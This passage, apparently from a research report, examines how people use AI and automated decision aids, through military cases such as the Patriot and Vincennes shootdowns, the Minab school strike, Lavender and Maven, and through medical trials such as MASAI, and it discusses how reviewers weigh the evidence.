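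Both studies gave the model the role of leader, whereas in decision support it would advise a human decision-maker. A more relevant wargame would give some expert teams a model as an adviser, leave others without one, and compare how often each group escalated. It could also vary how aggressive the model's advice was, to see how far the experts followed it.

In the Moment, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, studies whether people would hand difficult decisions, such as which casualty to treat first, to an AI that makes choices the way a trusted expert would. In early work published in 2024, Hu and colleagues wrote 62 medical triage scenarios and used prompts to steer language models towards attributes such as fairness or aversion to risk. The prompts could shift the models' choices in the intended direction. That is a necessary first step, but Hu and colleagues tested the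 models alone, without medics deciding whether to delegate to them. Researchers would also have to weigh a medic's willingness to delegate against how the casualties fared.

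## Records of AI and automated systems used in war

Unlike exercises, war involves real enemies and real stakes, but its records are less complete. Official inquiries are usually the most reliable source, because investigators can read a system's logs and question its crew. When an inquiry stays secret, outsiders learn only what people leak. Journalists seldom see logs, and outside monitors who count the dead usually can't tell which strikes involved AI.

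### Patriot batteries in 2003

The best-documented cases involve air-defence systems that followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and launched in self-defence.

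A person therefore chose to fire, on poor evidence. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, which was too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

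This is only partly a case of automation bias, because the crew did look for other evidence, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm what the machine showed.

On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US investigators concluded that Patriot crews had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the operating mode contributed. After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby, but the system was still in automatic mode. When a false missile track appeared, an officer told the battery to make its launchers ready. The officer apparently meant this only as preparation, but the system fired because nothing except standby had been stopping it.

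In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It reported that the system operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attack, and that operators had learned to trust the software. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots engaged nine missiles and two friendly jets, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

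With those proportions, even very accurate software would raise a large share of false alarms. Suppose it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and never overlooked a real one. It would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. If the enemy fired 900 missiles and the air traffic stayed the same, that share would be under half a percent. Calibrated trust in an alarm therefore depends on the ratio of missiles to friendly flights as well as on the software's accuracy, and the crews had trained for a war with a different ratio.

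The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the Patriot for many years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that putting a person in charge achieves little unless that person has the expertise to judge what the system is doing.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Unlike the Patriot crews, who acted on a machine's mistake, the Vincennes crew misread correct data from the ship's system.

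Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation compared the crew's statements with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. An operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left, and the crew kept treating the contact as an F-14. The captain had less than four minutes to decide, got no reply to the ship's radio warnings, and authorised the launch. Aegis was not in an automatic firing mode.

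Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. He also thought that a captain who had relied on the Aegis data alone might not have fired. His account suggests that human judgement can introduce errors as well as catch the machine's.

The display made the mistake easier because it showed altitude as a number on a small screen, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens the captain watched. The Navy began a research programme on tactical decisions under stress.

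The frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, later wrote that the officers on Sides had judged that it was not a threat. That doesn't show that Aegis caused the error, because Sides was not in a gun battle at the time.

### How Patriot and Aegis crews manage autonomy

Patriot and Aegis have similar modes, but Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre, found that their crews use them differently. An Aegis captain decides in advance which rules, called doctrine statements, the system will apply to each kind of threat. For example, the ship might fire automatically at fast, low missiles from one direction while a person approves every other shot. The crew can also use a physical switch to block all launches. Patriot crews in 2003 relied much more on classification rules that other people had written, and their training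 encouraged them to trust the results.

A good argument for the naval approach, which Scharre favours, is that people who choose the rules for a particular mission have to think about when those rules will fail and are more likely to know what the system will do next. Lieutenant White might have survived if the Patriot officer in April 2003 had understood that "ready" meant the system would fire.

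The record doesn't prove that Aegis is safer than Patriot. The two systems protect different things, and a ship's captain has far more experience than a typical Patriot operator. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft the crews of either system correctly spared, so their error rates can't be compared. Requiring a separate approval for each shot might have saved the Hornet that a Patriot shot down in 2003, but people chose to fire at both the Tornado and the airliner.

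### The strike on the school in Minab

The Pentagon has kept secret the official inquiry into the case that bears most directly on AI decision support. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm, recorded at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), members of Congress cited reports of at least 175 deaths, which they said would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

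The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* cites US officials and others familiar with the preliminary inquiry as saying that it held the United States responsible for a Tomahawk missile strike on the school. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded on the record in May only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

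The UN mission went further on 17 September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strikes on the school and a sports facility, and that both were war crimes, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

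Press accounts differ on which crime the mission named. EconoTimes quotes it as "making a civilian object the object of an attack", while Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes "launching an indiscriminate attack". Anzalone also reports that the mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for a neighbouring military site had hit the school by accident. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators judged US forces to have acted recklessly. These findings are compatible, since a force can deliberately aim at a building and still be reckless about what the building is.

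### How the school became a target

Almost everything known about the decisions inside the US military comes from unnamed people. EconoTimes summarises what people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg. In their account, military records still described the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The Maven Smart System, the targeting software that US troops had practised with in exercises, then included the school among the sites recommended for attack on the first day.

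The outdated record is the best-supported part of this account, because the officials who spoke to The New York Times also described old data. They said investigators did not yet fully understand how the data had reached Central Command. A later Los Angeles Times report, which The Decoder summarises, partly explains this. An analyst wrote a note in 2019 that identified the site as a school, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected.

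Staff may also have ignored a more general warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report based on three unnamed sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Such an alert is less useful than a note that the building is a school. If hundreds of targets carried the same alert, a hurried analyst would have had little reason to pick out this one.

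The specialists whose job was to prevent civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions that changed the team's role. They might have checked what the building was used for, but no published evidence shows that they would have reviewed this target in time.

Maven's contribution is harder to isolate. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Bloomberg's sources said that it cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Semafor's earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited sources who blamed people and not AI. Both accounts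 could be right. Maven may have processed a false record as designed, and its speed and apparent authority may have made people less likely to question the result.

Pentagon officials say that commanders, not Maven, decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final call, though this was his own assessment and not a finding of the inquiry. Bloomberg also described the software as informing a human decision, so the formal arrangement was probably consent. But the public record does not show who approved this target, what the screen displayed or how long the review took. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

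The school might have been hit even without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence staff located a Yugoslav military agency at the wrong address and databases did not show that the embassy had moved. A planner working by hand in 2026 would have found the same false entry for Minab. Slower work might have given someone time to notice the school or kept the site off the first day's list, or it might have made no difference.

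### Central Command's changes and the unpublished inquiry

Central Command has since changed its procedures, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). It made dozens of changes to Maven with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the software. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more publicly available information and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

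The public information may help most because it comes from outside the military's own records. A street map that shows a school might reveal an error that a program would miss by comparing two copies of the same wrong entry. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a false record can remain there after the software has flagged it.

If CNN's sources are right, the platform already contained warnings before the strike. Adding more will not help if people ignore them. A stronger rule would keep a target off the list until someone had confirmed its current use. That would slow planning, and commanders would be tempted to waive the rule during a large campaign.

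The inquiry has moved slowly. Pentagon officials said they had given it to a general from outside Central Command, and members of Congress said the general submitted a first version in April. Egypt Independent reported that Central Command then held on to the report. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted Cooper as saying on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final public account, although an unnamed official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

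On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked when the inquiry would be released. Two days later Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. EconoTimes described the inquiry as still unpublished on 23 October, and no public version appears to have been released by early December.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

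Public evidence about Israel's AI systems comes only from journalists' interviews and the military's replies, and no inquiry has been published or leaked. One system, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system had produced 100 in a day. The claim has a named source, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were valid.

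In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the system rated how likely each person was to belong to an armed group and marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They also said a check of several hundred cases had found it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

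If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. But the speed matters less than what the officer checked. According to the sources, Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, or people who had the same name as a militant. Most of them would presumably be men, so checking only that a target was male would miss nearly all of these errors, even if the officer spent an hour on each person.

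The size of the list also depended on where officers set the cut-off score. With a lower cut-off, the software marks more people, and those added are the least certain cases. An error rate measured at one cut-off would therefore understate the error rate at a lower one.

The IDF denied to journalists that it used an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful.

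Part of this dispute is about words, since a database can hold scores and busy officers can skip a careful review that the rules require. But the officers said the system rated people, and the IDF said it did not predict who was a militant. Both statements can't be true in their ordinary sense. Six sources who agree are better evidence than one, though they may have worked in the same units and seen only part of the process. The 20-second figure describes how some officers worked and is not an average from a log. The IDF could show how long reviews took by releasing the review times, but it has not done so.

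### Maven in Syria and Iraq

Journalists have also found uses of Maven from before the Iran war. The clearest example is from 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the AI spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. A man known as Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm.

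The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is accurate, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people wrongly took it for a threat. The detection would have counted as a success in a test of how well Maven detects vehicles.

By 2024 the Pentagon was more open about using Maven. After US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that February, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify them, as Airwars recounts. The Iraqi government said civilian sites were among those hit. These statements don't link any of Maven's recommendations to a particular death.

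Checking Maven's output against the raw data is often impractical. CSIS cites a satellite company's 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept tried to get around the secrecy by comparing numbers. According to Manson, the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software at a base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi, who wrote the analysis for both organisations, compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts:

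| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows. Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes and 19 from the increase in deaths per strike.

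Only those 19 might reflect worse targeting, and the evidence that they do is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and a little over one in five of 153 is about 32. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in four. A few strikes with many victims can also change the average number of deaths considerably.

The larger number of strikes has several possible explanations. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one. Maven may also have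 contributed, since its purpose was to find more targets faster.

The looser rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules. Researchers could improve the comparison by using only those nine months and the months just after Maven arrived. The sample would be small, and the result would still depend on how quickly the force began to use the software, but the change in rules would no longer be the main difference between the periods.

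Manson's book also reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on footage from there. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept itself concluded that this makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases.

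Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, is fair. The same data can't show that Maven increased it. Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war but offered no figures. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon.

### How failures combine

In each of the well-documented cases, several safeguards failed together. The jet's identification equipment, the battery's communications and the software's criteria all failed to protect the Tornado's crew. At Minab, an old record, an unread note, missing specialists and a hurried approval may all have contributed. A force that assumes such checks fail independently can easily overestimate its protection.

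Suppose a wrong target has to pass four checks, and each check misses 20 percent of errors. If the misses are independent, all four checks miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016 of wrong targets, or 1.6 in 1,000.

Suppose that each of the four checks misses 80 percent of errors on one day in ten, when staff are busy, and about 13 percent on other days. Each check still misses 20 percent on average. But on busy days about 41 percent of errors get past all four checks, which raises the overall rate to about 41 in 1,000, roughly 26 times what it would be if every day were the same. If more targets arrive on busy days, as they would at the start of a war, the rate is higher still. An auditor who tested each check separately on an average day would miss most of this risk.

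Case records help identify shared causes of this kind, but they can't be used to calculate error rates. Investigators look into a strike when it kills an allied pilot or more than a hundred children. They are much less likely to hear about a farm truck wrongly hit on an empty road, and when an analyst rejects a wrong target, there are no victims to count. Even a complete file on Minab would document one error but not how many targets staff reviewed correctly that day.

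A force could estimate how often errors get through by rechecking a random sample of approved and rejected targets, including strikes that nobody had complained about. It could measure how AI affects errors by introducing the same software in some commands months before others, under the same rules for approving strikes, and comparing the two groups. The reviewers would need evidence from outside the targeting database, because anyone relying on a record that still listed the school as a military site would have judged the Minab strike correct.

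## Field studies in medicine and other civilian work

In hospitals, researchers can often find out whether trained staff who used AI were right. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and a cancer registry later lists the tumours that doctors missed. Published military studies rarely include either kind of result. Civilian studies can therefore show how professionals handle AI output on real cases.

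### One radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could select the scans that needed a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives results for nearly 106,000 women. After each scan, a computer randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported reading or the usual two readers, so neither the women nor the staff taking the images knew the group. The radiologists did know, which could have affected how carefully they read.

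In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to read the scan before turning the marks on. People made every decision to call a woman back for more tests.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
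|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers than those without it, with 44 percent fewer readings. The increase in cancers found is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in readings follows almost automatically from the rule that only scans scoring 10 get a second reading, since only about 7 percent of scans scored that high. The 44 percent refers to the number of readings rather than the hours spent on them.

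The last two rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial's main outcome was the number of cancers that appear between screenings, because these include cancers that radiologists overlooked. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise this number by more than 20 percent. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so the trial narrowly met its aim. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the 12 percent as a reduction that AI achieved, which is more than the trial established.

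The higher share of cancers caught also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply that only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings (82 against 93). Random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers of tumours, so most of the other 65 probably correspond to tumours in the comparison group that were still undetected two years later. Finding such tumours early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

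### A rule for allocating attention

The MASAI score never decided whether a woman had cancer. It decided how much human attention her scan received. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give a breakdown for the first 80,000 women, half of whom were in the AI group:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
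|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second reading of the lowest-risk scans would have added 30,000 readings and found very little. The 1.2 percent of scans that the software rated riskiest contained more than half of the cancers that radiologists found.

Dropping the lowest group would have saved another two thirds of the readings but missed at least 6 of the 244 cancers. The trial kept at least one reader for every scan, whereas the launcher example left 260 vehicles unexamined. A targeting cell that applied the Swedish rule to 300 vehicles an hour, with a second look at the top 8 percent, would need 324 reviews an hour. At 30 seconds each, that is 162 minutes of work, or nearly three analysts. A cell without that many analysts could at least check a random sample of low-ranked vehicles to learn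 what its cut-off misses.

The radiologists had instructions to call back every woman the software ranked in the riskiest 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they called back only 39 percent of them. This partly explains why false alarms barely increased.

MASAI can't show which part of the arrangement helped, because radiologists knew the score, saw the marks and had a colleague's opinion on the riskiest scans. The designers hoped that knowing the score would itself make radiologists more alert on risky scans and less inclined to raise false alarms on safe ones. The trial also had no group in which the software read alone, so it can't test synergy.

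Radiologists may also have improved with practice. In the first 80,000 women, those using AI found 20 percent more cancers than those without it. Subtracting these women from the full results leaves 94 cancers found with AI and 59 without, or nearly 60 percent more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned from the test results of women they had called back. This explanation is plausible, but a change of this size could also be due to chance.

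### Why an accurate AI did not help radiologists

An older experiment gave a less encouraging result. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The figures here are from a 2026 revision of the paper.

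The AI, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78 percent of the 227 radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five specialists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test. When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own estimates moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Access to clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy slightly.

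The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and got worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. Someone who combined information correctly would not do worse, on average, for having more of it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

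Both mistakes are easiest to see in odds. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, and each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Agarwal and colleagues describe a radiologist's final judgement as:

log(final odds) = b·log(AI's evidence) + d·log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who weighs independent evidence correctly has b = 1 and d = 1. The radiologists' estimated values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

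Suppose a radiologist thinks disease is 50 percent likely, which is odds of 1 to 1. The AI then supplies new evidence that should divide the odds by 16, leaving a probability of about 6 percent. With b = 0.26, the radiologist underweights that evidence, dividing the odds by only about 2 (16 to the power of 0.26), and still thinks disease is 33 percent likely.

As an example of double-counting, suppose 20 percent of patients have the disease. The radiologist notices a faint shadow that multiplies the odds by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50 percent. The AI also estimates 50 percent, but entirely because of the same shadow, so the probability should stay at 50 percent. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent multiplies the odds by 4 again, reaching 4:1, or 80 percent.

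A radiologist who makes both mistakes ends up at about 59 percent. Underweighting the AI limits the damage here, so a course that taught radiologists to give the AI full weight, without teaching them about shared evidence, would make the error worse by moving this estimate from 59 to 80 percent. The example also suggests why middling AI estimates did harm. An estimate of 50 percent is well above the usual 20 percent, so it raises the radiologist's own estimate even though it sounds neutral.

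An analyst can double-count evidence in the same way. If the software labels a vehicle "launcher" because of a long shape on its roof, and the analyst suspects a launcher because of the same shape, their agreement is closer to one observation than two. A radio intercept from the vehicle would be separate evidence. A display that showed which sensor each label came from would help the analyst tell the two cases apart.

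Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists behaved, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the physician Eric Topol later argued for a clear separation of roles, according to the radiology society RSNA (2025). A military force that requires a person to approve each target could still use AI mainly to decide which cases get more human attention.

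MASAI seems to contradict this advice, because its radiologists read scans together with AI and did well. The kind of help may explain the difference, since a radiologist can examine the spot marked on a mammogram but has nothing to check when given only a probability. MASAI also made a different comparison, because it changed the number of readers as well as the information they had.

### Detection after AI is switched off

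The MASAI radiologists had their software whenever the rules called for it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened when experienced doctors had to work without AI again after using it. At four Polish centres, 19 endoscopists used a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres began using software that highlights possible growths on the screen, but only on some days.

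In the three months before they began using the software, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, on days when the software was off, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648. The fall of 6 percentage points is statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This fall looks like the loss of readiness that Bainbridge predicted, but the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres went from 795 examinations to 1,382. The endoscopists were therefore busier and saw a somewhat different mix of patients. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but no adjustment could account for the heavier workload. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest drops,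 as would happen if their earlier rates had been high by chance.

On days with the software on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the original 28.4 percent. A general cause such as workload could explain why both later figures were lower, but so could a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for. The study provides no way to distinguish these explanations.

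*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also reports critics' objection that other measures did not fall significantly. The objection is weaker for the number of adenomas per examination, which fell by a fifth and only just missed significance, than for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, where the rate hardly changed.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. A lapse of attention seems more likely, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people used to AI may become less focused without it. The remedy would differ, because attention might return within days while a lost skill needs retraining. Margondai and colleagues describe aviation research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If targeting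 is similar, drills without the software should make analysts identify ambiguous vehicles, not just operate the controls.

The Polish centres' use of days with and without AI is worth copying. A military force could switch off its ranking software on randomly chosen shifts and plant known targets in the video. It would also need results from before the software was introduced and from units without it.

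### Trials in emergency departments and clinics

Emergency medicine is closer to military work in its pace and uncertainty. ReachMD describes a trial in a Dutch emergency department that randomly assigned 1,303 patients to ordinary care or to care in which doctors also saw a computer's estimate of the patient's risk of dying within 31 days. Doctors saw the estimate only after examining the patient and making a preliminary plan. They rarely changed the plan, and the two groups had similar admissions, lengths of stay and use of intensive care.

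Showing the score late protects the doctor's independent judgement, much as the West Point experiment did by asking cadets to answer first, but a finished plan is harder to change. A doctor also can't tell from a risk score alone what to do differently. A commander who learns that a strike has a "high risk" of civilian harm has a similar problem unless the software also shows which building or road causes the risk.

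Clearer advice from AI can improve decisions. Digital Watch's *AI shows promise in supporting emergency medical decisions* describes a simulation of children's trauma care in which 35 emergency clinicians made the right decision 64.4 percent of the time when they had AI information and recommendations, and 56.3 percent of the time when they had only the information. These averages include both good and bad recommendations, so they don't contradict the laboratory finding that people decide worse when a recommendation is wrong.

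University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports a large randomised trial of a generative AI tool. Clinicians made better decisions with the tool, but patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly. Many primary care patients would recover with or without it, which makes an effect hard to detect. The result is still a reason for caution about exercises such as DASH, where judges score plans but nobody can observe what the plans would have achieved.

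Most of the well-established gains from AI in medicine are in detection. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors scored 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The model is now old, and the cases were written descriptions. But open-ended diagnosis is more like choosing a course of action than reading a mammogram is, so the MASAI mammography trial is better evidence that AI can help find launchers than that it can help plan how to attack them.

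### What transfers to military use

The findings about human habits probably transfer best to military work. The radiologists and endoscopists in these studies were trained professionals doing familiar work, so expertise alone does not prevent people from misusing AI. The pace can also be similar. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour, or one every 72 seconds. The US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour happens to give a team of 20 the same 72 seconds of combined working time per decision. However, a decision about a moving launcher can't be put off until the next day, as reading a mammogram can.

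Errors can do serious harm in both medicine and targeting, but medicine has more chances to correct them. In MASAI's AI group, about 70 percent of the women whom radiologists called back did not have cancer. That is tolerable because further tests come before any treatment. A target list with the same share of errors would be disastrous if strikes followed directly from it. The Swedish rule is therefore much better suited to an early stage of targeting, where a high score leads to more surveillance, than to final approval.

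Medicine also provides feedback that war mostly lacks. A radiologist can learn within weeks whether a suspicious spot was cancer. Images taken after a strike show whether the building was destroyed, but give little evidence of whether it was the right building. Analysts who reject a target may never learn what it was. If the MASAI radiologists improved through feedback, analysts using similar software may not.

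Conditions are also more stable in medicine. MASAI used one brand of mammography machine, one version of the software and one country's screening programme. Software can fail in a new setting even without an enemy. Sánchez cites a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that scored only 0.63 in a test by outside researchers, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Maven's early models did badly in unfamiliar terrain, perhaps for similar reasons.

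Military use also differs from cancer screening because an enemy can learn the scoring rule and exploit it. An enemy who knew that high scores get two looks could put out 100 decoys that score 10. These would add 200 reviews to the workload of the cell with 324 an hour, and a real launcher disguised to score 3 would get a single hurried look. No civilian trial described here measures how well a rule for allocating reviewers' attention works when someone is trying to exploit it.

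A force could measure that by running its own version of MASAI on archived drone video from places that troops later searched on foot, so the right answers are known. A computer would randomly assign each clip either to two analysts or to the software's rule, and analysts would review the clips during ordinary shifts. A separate team playing the enemy would add decoys and disguised vehicles, and see the software's earlier mistakes before each new round.

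## How systematic reviews select studies and what they conclude

A single experiment covers one task, one system and one group of people, so researchers also combine many studies in systematic reviews. A review's conclusions apply only to the studies it includes, so the rules for selecting studies matter as much as the findings. A review can leave out most military research without anyone intending it to.

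### From a question to a set of studies

Reviewers begin with a question, such as whether analysts make fewer mistakes when software labels vehicles for them. They choose databases of published research and write a search string, a combination of words that a paper must contain, usually in its title, abstract or keywords. After removing duplicates, they read the titles and abstracts and discard clearly irrelevant papers. They read the rest in full and exclude any that don't meet their criteria, for example because nobody tested the software on people. Many reviewers then check the quality of the remaining studies, such as whether the researchers assigned people to conditions at random and how many participants dropped out, so that a badly flawed study can count for less.

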